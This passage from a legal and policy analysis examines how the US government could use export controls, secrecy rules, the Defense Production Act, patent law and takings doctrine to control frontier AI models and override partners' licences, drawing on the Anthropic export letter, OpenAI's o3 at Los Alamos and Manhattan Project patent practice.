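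The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government an early preview and worked with it to reduce the risks. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States".

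Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality on that scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic said the concern was reported ways to jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards.

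The letter's legal basis was open to dispute. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, reported that the letter cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) lets the department notify a company individually that it needs a licence because its exports might end up with foreign military intelligence. The department had sent similar letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about products bound for China. Nvidia's chips physically leave the country, however, whereas a customer abroad who uses Claude receives only answers. Rozenshtein questions whether such remote access is an export, and the department's earlier advice on cloud software had suggested it was not.

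No court seems to have settled the question before the department lifted the controls. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it did so on 30 June, after a review of the security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

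Existing contracts did not protect anyone's access during those 18 days. With a single unpublished letter, the government interrupted both Anthropic's direct sales and its sales through the cloud companies, without having to buy the models, prove a breach or cancel any contract. The contracts could resume once the controls were gone.

However, the letter is a poor template for keeping a laboratory's work away from a cloud partner. It concerned foreign nationals, and American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were American. Microsoft knows its engineers' nationalities, so it could comply with a similar order by assigning only American staff to the model and keeping the weights in the United States. The letter also gave the government no copy of the models and no right to run them.

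OpenAI avoided a similar order. At the government's request, it first released its new models that month to a "small group of trusted partners" (quoted in Mayer Brown) whose names it had shared with officials. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished its framework for such releases in early August but declined to publish it. Conner notes that outsiders still do not know which models it covers. A partner that has paid for years of future models therefore cannot tell which ones the government might hold back.

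### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best real example of a commercial model behind a secrecy barrier is at Los Alamos. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network. The other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado.

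In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, then one of the company's most capable models. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which is based on a visit to the laboratory, and van der Weij quotes it in an online post.

The date of the network move is a little unclear. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), an article from that same month, described the move as under way, while Vox dates it to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". The move probably took several months. The laboratory planned to use the machine to study, among other things,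 how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

Microsoft's role is hard to determine. In January OpenAI thanked Microsoft for helping to make the deployment possible but did not say what Microsoft did. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that both companies would deploy the model. Neither of the laboratory's two announcements mentions Microsoft. Venado is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips, so it is not part of Azure, and the person with the briefcases came from OpenAI. Microsoft may have contributed little more than its consent as exclusive licensee.

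Grider, a laboratory official, told Vox that demand for the system was overwhelming and that scientists had come to depend on it faster than expected. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (July 2026) describes two new supercomputers for the laboratory, Mission and Vision, which will run both simulations and AI agents and should be fully in service in 2027 and 2028. According to Scientific American, seven of the 26 challenges in the department's wider AI programme, the Genesis Mission, concern nuclear weapons and national security.

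Venado is good evidence that a government can use a finished commercial model in secret without interfering with anyone's licence. OpenAI kept its own copy of o3 and continued to sell it, and Microsoft's rights to o3 did not depend on the copy in New Mexico. The scientists' prompts and the model's answers stay on the classified network, and Microsoft has no evident claim to them.

Training a new model would raise problems that have not come up on Venado. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI mentioned any plan to train one there, or even to finetune o3. OpenAI supplied a finished model, so nobody had to decide whether Microsoft's licence from OpenAI covered something OpenAI made for the government. Venado is also far too small for frontier training, with 2,560 of the combined chips that do most of its AI work, compared with the more than a million Amazon chips used for Claude.

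OpenAI promised in its announcement that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and review how scientists used the model. This role would matter much more in a laboratory that trained models. At Venado the researchers learn how physicists use o3, but in a training laboratory they would learn what makes the next model better, and most of that knowledge would probably be unclassified.

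### The partners' classified clouds

Secrecy is a fairly weak barrier for the cloud partners because they already do classified work for the government. Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret work in 2014, under a contract with the CIA, and Microsoft and Google later won approval for similar services. In 2022 the Defense Department chose all three, along with Oracle, for a contract worth up to $9 billion that covers every level of classification. These companies employ many people with security clearances, in buildings that the government has approved.

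Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. A government that objected to Microsoft holding a classified model would have to explain why it trusted the company with other secrets.

The government trusts Microsoft with classified information for particular jobs. If an agency hires Microsoft to host a model, Microsoft's engineers need access to the machines that run it, and perhaps to the weights. They do not need to copy the weights into a commercial product or study how OpenAI trained them, and doing either with classified material would be a crime. OpenAI's promise to Microsoft does not change this, because only the government can decide who needs to know.

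The objection is stronger if the laboratory rents its computing from a partner. Microsoft would then physically hold the classified weights, and only the law would stop it from using them for itself. If officials later declassified the model, Microsoft would not have to ask OpenAI for a copy. An agency can avoid this by owning the machines, as Los Alamos does, or by hiring a host that has no rights in the model. The second option is becoming easier. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, would run its service for intelligence and defence agencies in data centres approved for highly classified work.

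### When the secrecy ends

A secrecy rule suspends Microsoft's claim to a model but leaves the licence in force, so Microsoft can renew the claim if the rule stops applying. Suppose OpenAI trains a classified model for an Energy Department laboratory in 2028, and officials declassify it in 2030 so that university scientists can use it. Microsoft's licence would still have at least two years left. The government would still own the model, but declassification would lift the main restriction on OpenAI's right to use it privately. If OpenAI then took a copy for its own products and got permission to license it, Microsoft could ask for a copy too.

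In many cases the licence would expire before the secrecy ended. An official who classifies something has to set a date or event for its release. Where no earlier date suits, the normal period is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 for especially sensitive material. Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, unless the companies extend it again as they did in 2025, but a model classified in 2028 on the ten-year schedule would stay secret until 2038. Restricted data could stay secret even longer.

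The government controls the timing, which protects it a good deal but makes the laboratory somewhat less useful. A model that can help with weapons may also be good at chemistry or medicine, and officials will want to share it with people without clearance. Each time, they would have to ask whether OpenAI would then owe Microsoft a copy.

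## Government powers to override private contracts, and the price

Secrecy can keep a laboratory's model from Microsoft for years, but it does not end the licence. To end the licence without Microsoft's consent, the government would need a legal power to override a private contract, and it might have to pay for using it. The fourth premise of the obstacle argument is that the government cannot remove a partner's right at a cost it would accept. That cost could be nothing or the full market value of the licence, depending on which power officials use and how a court classifies the result.

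### The Defense Production Act in December 2026

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Under Title I, the President can require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other work. Title III provides money to expand production.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), it lapsed in October and November 2025, and a defence bill that December extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law on 2 September.

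The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but most of it will lapse again within days unless Congress extends it. Officials were still using it in October, when the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million under Title III for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

A lapse matters most for Title I, because agencies lose their authority to give new orders priority. In *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert about the 2025 gap, the law firm Haynes Boone expected this to affect contractors more widely than anything else. A few sections never expire, including 50 U.S.C. 4557, which protects companies that break other contracts to obey orders under the Act.

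A longer renewal could come with narrower powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill. Presidents can declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the new condition might not do much to restrain a determined administration.

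### What officials can order a developer to do

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains a priorities power and an allocation power. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that agencies regularly use the priorities power to move their orders to the front of a supplier's queue, including for software. The allocation power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government used it to ration metals during the Korean War and has barely used it since.

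The government pays the supplier's normal price for a priority order, because section 4557 forbids the supplier to charge more or impose worse terms than it does for comparable orders. A company that wilfully refuses a valid order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

Whether the order is valid depends on what officials ask for. Rozenshtein notes that a company may by default reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. OpenAI has already delivered weights to Los Alamos, so it would have trouble arguing that weights are an item it does not supply. Anthropic would have a better argument, because it has supplied Claude to the military through partners' platforms and does not appear to have given any agency a set of weights to keep.

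An order to operate a laboratory would be harder to defend than either, since neither company does that for anyone. Some agencies have interpreted the Act as covering products a company does not ordinarily make, but Rozenshtein cites an objection from James Baker, a former military appeals judge, that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Courts have also become more sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under ambiguous statutes. Even a valid order would bind only the company, so its researchers could resign.

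### Immunity for broken contracts

Under section 4557, nobody owes damages for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

A federal appeals court read this immunity broadly in Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas (1976). Eastern had ordered about a hundred passenger jets in the 1960s, and they arrived roughly 80 days late on average. The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War, saying military orders had taken priority for engines, parts and labour. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. The government had obtained much of that priority through telephone calls and meetings, without formal orders, but the court held that the immunity covered informal demands too. It threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

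OpenAI could probably use the same defence if it delivered a commercial model late because officials had informally asked it to put a laboratory first. It would have to prove that the request relied on the Act and caused the delay, and a general wish to please the government would not be enough.

The immunity shifts the loss to the disappointed customer, not to the government. In Hercules v. United States (1996), manufacturers that had produced the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act wanted the government to repay what they had spent settling with veterans. The Supreme Court refused because the section provided "immunity, not indemnity". If an order made OpenAI break a promise to Microsoft, Microsoft could not recover damages from OpenAI, and the Act contains no fund to compensate it. It is less clear that the immunity would excuse shortfall payments under Anthropic's minimum spending commitments,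 which are arguably an agreed price rather than damages.

### Why an order to supply the government leaves the partner's access alone

Priority orders were designed for goods in limited supply. If the Air Force takes the next fifty engines, an airline has to wait. But OpenAI can give the government a copy of a model's weights and still give Microsoft the same weights. Because OpenAI could obey the order without refusing Microsoft anything, a refusal would not result from compliance, and section 4557 would not excuse it.

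Chips and researchers' time are limited. If a laboratory's order took over the chips OpenAI had planned to use to train its next commercial model, Microsoft would still get that model, but later than expected, and it would probably have no claim for the delay.

The Act is more useful against a right to exclude. If Microsoft's research rights survive and are still exclusive, OpenAI may be unable to license its methods to a replacement operator. An order under the Act to license them would give OpenAI a defence if Microsoft complained. The April 2026 amendment already removed the equivalent problem for finished models.

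Officials might instead use the allocation power to order OpenAI to deliver a particular model only to the government. They could cite the language about conditions, but this would be a very aggressive use of a power that courts have hardly examined. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, the President must find that it is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. A model is a file that anyone holding it can easily copy, so it is not scarce in the usual sense. Officials could reply that the computing needed to run it is scarce, but that would justify rationing the computing rather than the file.

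Such an order would also affect only future deliveries. If Microsoft already had the weights, officials would have to order it to stop using or delete them. That would bar a private company from using something it lawfully held, which is much closer to seizure than to buying ahead of other customers.

### The threat against Anthropic

Officials threatened to use the Act against the frontier developer Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department wanted new terms that allowed all lawful uses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He warned that if it did not, the department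 would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the plan to use the Act and chose the designation and a government-wide ban instead. No court therefore had to decide whether an order under the Act would have been valid. In August the district court ruled the designation and the ban unlawful. It noted that Hegseth, in making his threat, had treated Anthropic as essential to national security, but soon afterwards called the company a danger to it. A month later, in separate litigation, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a Pentagon designation of Anthropic (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026; Law360, *DC Circ. Denies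 Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

Rozenshtein thought the government had a respectable argument on the contract terms. It could argue that Claude without the restrictions was the same model on different terms, though Anthropic could reply that it offered no such product to anyone. He considered forced retraining much harder to justify, partly because choices about how a model behaves might count as protected speech. A government laboratory that wanted to force a developer to train a new model would face the same objections.

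None of this was directed at Amazon or Google. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on the military's own use of Claude, and meeting all his demands would not have required changing what the cloud partners sold or hosted.

### Using patents and copyrights without permission

Under another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government can use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without the owner's consent. The owner cannot get an injunction, and its only remedy is to sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", which in patent cases is usually a royalty. The same rule protects a contractor that uses the patent or the work for the government with official authorisation, so it could also protect an operator.

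Officials can use the statute as a bargaining tool. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the health secretary suggested that the government might buy generic versions of Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Bayer soon agreed to sell the pills for 95 cents each instead of $1.77.

Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, which are most of what a developer owns. To use a secret training method, the government needs the information as well as permission. The statute does not let the government force a company to reveal anything, and federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison. An owner whose secret the government uses or publishes has to sue on other grounds, such as breach of contract or an unconstitutional taking.

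For a laboratory, section 1498 would help mainly with code. If OpenAI had left copyrighted training code on the government's machines and the agency wanted a new operator to run it, OpenAI could not use copyright to stop that, though it could still object that the code was secret. The statute would help very little with weights, which probably have no patent and may have no copyright. It would not limit Microsoft's access, because the government's freedom to use a work does not stop other licensees from using it.

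### Seizure needs an act of Congress

A President probably cannot take a model or cancel a licence without a statute. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. In an influential concurrence, Justice Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against its will.

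In 1952, Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but the government's lawyers considered the procedure too slow. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A President who seized a model today on general national security grounds would have to explain why Congress gave up the power that would have allowed it.

Some narrower seizure powers remain in force. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Model weights are probably not the kind of article Congress had in mind. Even if they are, taking over OpenAI's facilities would not cancel its obligations to Microsoft.

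Congress could pass a new law that ends Microsoft's licence by name, subject to the Fifth Amendment and other constitutional limits, because the Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies only to the states. A statute would also weaken Microsoft's position in court. Steel companies won an injunction against President Truman's 1952 seizure of their mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. When Congress has authorised a taking and the owner can sue for compensation, courts will generally not stop it, and the owner gets only money.

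### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a contract can count as property. Lynch v. United States (1934) concerned insurance policies that the government had sold to soldiers during the First World War and Congress had later cancelled. The Supreme Court held that "valid contracts are property", whether the other party is private or the United States.

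Taking trade secrets can also require the government to pay compensation. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential test data to get its products approved, and the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and could disclose some of it. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that Monsanto might be owed compensation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before or after that period because it had no such promise to rely on.

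Monsanto is a better precedent for OpenAI than for Microsoft. The Court treated the ability to exclude others as central to a trade secret, and OpenAI has that ability, while a non-exclusive licensee like Microsoft does not. The decision also gives an agency a reason to set its terms early, because if OpenAI brings its methods into a laboratory under a contract that lets the government share them with the next operator, it cannot later claim to have expected secrecy.

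Microsoft would rely on its contract, and two Supreme Court cases arising from the First World War reached opposite results on such claims. Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate at a price below the market. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the steel company's entire production for 1918 and told it not to perform Omnia's contract. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), the Court awarded Omnia nothing. It reasoned that the government had taken only the steel, and that the contract "was not appropriated but ended" as a consequence.

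Brooks-Scanlon, a lumber company, had a contract for a ship that was under construction when the government requisitioned it. Officials took over the contract itself and kept the benefit of the payments the company had already made. In Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States (1924), the Court held that the government had put itself in the buyer's place and owed the company the value of the contract.

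A 1931 case falls between these two. International Paper had a right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. The government requisitioned all the electricity the canal could produce, which left the paper mill without water. The government argued that it had dealt only with the power company, as it had dealt only with the steel company in Omnia. The Court disagreed because the paper company had a property right in the water, which the government had taken for its own purposes.

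### Which pattern a cancelled licence would follow

If Congress ended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models so that the government alone could decide who runs them, the government's lawyers would first cite Omnia. They would argue that the government had only ended the contract and had not taken Microsoft's place in it, since it did not want to run Office assistants and already had its own permission from OpenAI. In Omnia, ending a contract was not a taking, even though officials had expressly told the seller not to perform.

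After the September 2001 attacks, Congress moved airport screening from private contractors to federal employees, and Huntleigh, a screening company, lost its contracts with airlines. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that this was not a taking, because the government had taken over the work but not the contracts. The Supreme Court has also held that a law does not take property merely because it upsets existing contracts.

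Microsoft would answer that in each of those cases the government wanted something else, such as steel or safer airports, and the contract was in the way. Here the government would be targeting the licence itself. It would be buying exclusivity, which it can get only by removing the other rights holders, so it would gain exactly what Microsoft lost.

The best precedent for Microsoft may be Cienega Gardens v. United States (2003). Owners of low-income housing had a contract right to pay off their mortgages early after twenty years, which would free them from rent limits. Congress removed that right to keep the housing cheap. The same appeals court that later decided Huntleigh's case found a taking, and distinguished Omnia because Congress had aimed at the contract right itself. A 2007 decision in related litigation required closer proof of the owners' economic loss, so even a company that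 wins this argument may not collect much.

The result would probably differ between models Microsoft already has and models it only expects. If Microsoft has to delete weights it holds and has built products on, it resembles International Paper, which was already using the water, and would have the better argument. For a model OpenAI has not yet trained, Microsoft looks more like Omnia, which was still waiting for its steel. An order that only forbade OpenAI to deliver future models might therefore cost the government nothing, though Congress would weaken the government's defence by naming Microsoft's licence in the statute.

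The reason for the cancellation would also matter. If Congress banned everyone, including the government, from running a model that could help people make biological weapons, courts would treat the ban as safety regulation. They would weigh the economic harm, what Microsoft could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action. Microsoft would probably lose, because it signed its licence knowing that export controls and secrecy laws already limited what it could do with technology. The safety argument would be much weaker if the government banned private use of the model but kept running it itself.

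Amazon and Google may have no licence of this kind to cancel. A ban on hosting a particular Claude model would cost them fees and sales. That loss would resemble the one in *Omnia*, unless officials also took over their machines.

### Promises made by the government itself

The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government from liability when a general law prevents it from keeping its own contracts. In Horowitz v. United States (1925), a man bought silk from the army, and another government agency then stopped railway shipments of silk. By the time his silk arrived, the price had fallen. The Supreme Court held that the government owed him nothing, because the embargo was a public and general act and not an attempt to escape the sale.

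The doctrine would not apply to Microsoft's licence, since the government is not a party to it. It would matter if the government promised something to get a laboratory started. For example, if an agency agreed that Microsoft could use an unclassified model after two years, and Congress then restricted every model of that size, whoever had built it, the agency would have a good chance of avoiding liability.

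The government would be much less likely to avoid damages if Congress restricted only the laboratory's models. In United States v. Winstar (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing rivals, and Congress later abolished the rules. The government had to pay damages, in part because it had accepted the risk that the law would change. A well-advised cloud partner would ask the government to accept the same risk.

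### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in June, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts the figure for the following quarter at $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox.

These sums are what OpenAI pays Microsoft, mainly for Azure and through the revenue share, so they do not measure the cost of cancelling the licence. The licence lets Microsoft use what OpenAI makes. If Congress cancelled only the licence, OpenAI could go on renting Azure and sharing its revenue as before.

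A more drastic law would affect all of these. Suppose that from the start of 2028 Congress cancels the licence and requires OpenAI to do its training at a government site. The example below uses these assumptions:

- OpenAI's payments would otherwise stay at $40 billion a year, the current rate.
- A fifth of that, $8 billion, is revenue share, and the other $32 billion is for cloud services. The real split may be quite different.
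- Training accounts for half of the cloud sales.
- OpenAI's own sales fall by a quarter because its best researchers are busy at the laboratory.

| What Microsoft loses | Period | Size of the loss | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its cloud sales to OpenAI | 2028 to 2032 | $80 billion in sales | Mere frustration, so no payment |
| A quarter of the revenue share | 2028 to 2030 | $6 billion | Mere frustration, so no payment |
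| The licence | 2028 to 2032 | $3.8 billion for each $1 billion of yearly benefit | Probably a taking for models it already has, doubtful for future ones |

The $80 billion is the largest figure but the least likely to count toward compensation. Microsoft would save the cost of the chips and electricity, and could rent the capacity to someone else. Courts have also long refused to award compensation for business lost as a side effect of a taking. In Mitchell v. United States (1925), the government took a family's land for a weapons testing ground. It paid for the land but not for the family's ruined business of growing and canning a special kind of corn.

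Microsoft's claim would be stronger if Congress went further and cancelled OpenAI's commitment to buy Azure services or its duty to share revenue. Microsoft's rights to these are also contract rights, and a law aimed directly at them could be a taking under the reasoning in Cienega Gardens. A government that wanted to limit the compensation it might owe would leave both obligations in place and let the companies dispute what OpenAI still owed.

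### Why the licence has no public price

The licence value in the table is the extra profit Microsoft makes over five years by using OpenAI's models instead of its next best choice, discounted to 2028 at 10 percent a year. The licence is worth about $11 billion if that profit is $3 billion a year, and about $38 billion if it is $10 billion a year. Published figures are not enough to tell which estimate is closer.

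Microsoft's accounts do not report this benefit separately. Microsoft has paid OpenAI no revenue share since April 2026, so there is no royalty to use as a price. The $13 billion that Microsoft committed to OpenAI bought shares, cloud business and the licence together. Nobody else appears to have bought similar rights to a frontier developer's models, so a court would have no comparable sale to use.

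The licence's value also depends on how good the substitutes are. Microsoft already buys Anthropic's models and develops its own. If these are nearly as good as OpenAI's, Microsoft's main loss would be having to pay for something it now gets free. If OpenAI pulled far ahead in 2029, the licence would be worth much more, and a court valuing it in 2028 would have to guess how likely that was.

Just compensation is based on what the owner has lost, not on what the government gains. Microsoft therefore could not charge extra because exclusive control of a model was worth a great deal to national security, although it could do so in a negotiation.

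## Removing partners' rights by agreement

Microsoft has agreed three times since the start of 2025 to give up parts of its position with OpenAI, apparently getting something in return each time. These agreements weaken the obstacle argument's fourth premise, about the cost of removing a partner's right. But nearly everything Microsoft gave up was a right to exclude others, and it has kept almost all of its access to OpenAI's models.

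### What Microsoft has traded so far

In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. Microsoft (2025) announced the change alongside a "new, large Azure commitment" from OpenAI. When Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal that October, it got the $250 billion Azure purchase and two more years of model rights. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's support for its reorganisation, which probably increased what Microsoft could get in return. In April 2026 Microsoft let its licence become non-exclusive. It stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and its income from OpenAI no longer depended on whether anyone declared AGI. The companies never said which benefits were given in exchange for which concessions, so pairing them this way is an inference.

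The last of these trades followed a public quarrel. In a joint statement that February, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents, would stay on Azure. By March Microsoft was considering suing over a $50 billion deal that gave Amazon a role in selling Frontier, according to The Financial Express' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (2026). "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). No suit followed (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft gave up the exclusivity it had threatened to defend less than six weeks earlier.

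There is less evidence about how Microsoft bargains over access, but two requests that OpenAI made in 2025 provide some. Microsoft's contract then entitled it to the technology of companies that OpenAI bought. Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal* reports that OpenAI asked for an exception when it bought io, a hardware start-up, and Microsoft agreed because it had no plans to make consumer AI devices. OpenAI then asked for another exception so that it could buy the coding-tool company Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf's managers did not want Microsoft to see their technology. Microsoft refused because Windsurf competed with its own coding products.

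The purchase collapsed in July 2025, partly for that reason, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology for $2.4 billion. The October agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights. Microsoft seems willing to give up access only where it has no product to protect. It would probably give up access to a model that only simulates warheads, as it did with io, but would be more likely to insist on access to a general-purpose model that also writes good code, as it did with Windsurf.

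### Contract terms that could remove or limit a right

A government that wanted OpenAI as an operator could ask for several kinds of terms. These differ mainly in whether they affect OpenAI's existing background work or only work done under the contract.

| Tool | Example of a term | Effect on background work | Effect on contract work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Microsoft's licence does not cover anything first produced under a named federal contract | None | Removes the right |
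| Separate operating company | A new company runs the laboratory, holds nothing that Microsoft has licensed and promises Microsoft nothing | None | Prevents a right from arising |
| Use limit | Microsoft may run a model in its products but may not retrain it | Narrows the right | Narrows the right |
| Delay | Microsoft's access begins two years after training ends | None if Microsoft already has a copy | Postpones the right |
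| Buyout | Microsoft deletes a named model and gives up its rights to it for a fee | Removes the right | Removes the right, if the terms include future models |
| Clearance before award | OpenAI discloses every prior right and obtains written releases | Depends on the releases | Depends on the releases |

Of these options, a waiver would probably take the least from Microsoft, which would give up only things that do not yet exist. The main weakness is the difficulty of setting the waiver's scope. It would have to cover any copies of a model that OpenAI later takes out for its own use, as well as methods that staff carry back to headquarters. The companies could dispute the origin of those methods for years.

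In principle, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could demand the separate company's models if the company held none of OpenAI's property and had promised nothing to either of them. But the company would still need OpenAI's methods, so it would have to license them for use at the laboratory without owing OpenAI any improvements in return. OpenAI would be lending its best people to a project it could not officially learn from, and would want to be paid for that.

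Use limits have a precedent in the compute thresholds of October 2025, which restricted how large a model Microsoft could build with OpenAI's intellectual property. A use limit can apply to a model that Microsoft already holds, so it is more useful for background work than a waiver. But Microsoft would still have the weights, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it had finetuned them inside its own data centres, so the limit would need inspections or at least detailed logs.

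A delay could have a large effect because Microsoft's licence ends in 2032. If OpenAI finished a model at the start of 2029, a two-year delay would give Microsoft two years of access instead of four. With the same delay, Microsoft would never get a model finished after 2030 unless the companies extended the licence. Microsoft might therefore charge nearly as much for a long delay as for a waiver. If the companies did extend the licence, the government would lose most of what it had paid for, so the delay agreement would need a clause preventing an extension from reviving the right.

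Only a buyout can remove Microsoft's rights to an existing model completely. The buyout need not include Microsoft's shares, which carry no right to hold weights. CBS News put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June 2026, which would make Microsoft's last reported stake worth about $230 billion. A fee for one model would be much smaller. It would be difficult to make sure that Microsoft kept nothing, since it may have backups, finetuned versions and smaller models that it trained on the original's answers. It may also have customers using the model.

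Under clearance before award, the agency would refuse to sign until OpenAI had listed everyone with a claim to its models or methods and obtained releases from them. This leaves the work to OpenAI, which made the promises, but it also lets Microsoft block the award by withholding a release. If the agency demanded releases for all background work, it might get no bidders. It would do better to demand full disclosure but require releases only for contract work and the particular models it plans to build on.

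### Patents in the Manhattan Project

The best-documented attempt to keep private rights out of a secret government programme took place during the Manhattan Project. *Patenting the bomb*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes how the government secretly tried to acquire a monopoly on patents for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, which he calls an "ad hoc attempt at legal control". According to WVIA (2008), officials worried that scientists might use their patents to control how others used their inventions, and that a private inventor might patent something first.

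Many contractors had started work under what officials called the long-form clause, which let contractors keep title to their inventions and gave the government a free licence for military and national defence purposes. For relevant inventions a contractor had made earlier, the government got only an option to buy a licence at a reasonable royalty. Under the short-form clause, a government contracting officer decided who would own each invention.

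In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt directed the government to control as much of the atomic bomb project as possible through patents. The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the project, says officials then renegotiated long-form contracts into short-form ones and backdated the change to the start of each contract. If a company's work changed later, officials usually waited until it needed an extension or a new contract, and negotiated a new patent clause as part of it. An agency could do the same with an AI laboratory, since it would have to renew the operator's contract at least every five years.

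DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, gave up more than the government asked. It insisted on keeping no patent rights from the Hanford contract and on having no duty to report inventions. It also wanted the University of Chicago, whose scientists had done much of the underlying research, to confirm that an invention belonged to a DuPont employee before that employee signed a patent application. DuPont kept the standard clauses in its other contracts.

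General Electric bargained harder, proposing in three contracts to keep title to any invention that neither controlled the project nor was important to it, with a licence for the government. It later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts, but its version stayed in some production contracts. Local officials then copied General Electric's clause into other companies' contracts because they thought it was standard, and the patent staff had to renegotiate several of them. An agency that grants one developer an exception could easily have the same problem.

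For companies with an established business in related technology, the District separated the project's field from everything outside it. A March 1944 circular let a company doing routine work in its usual line of business keep a sole licence outside the field. A company with its own research in the area kept a non-exclusive licence there, and a company doing basic research for the project had no guaranteed rights. The government took title in each case unless the contracting officer decided otherwise.

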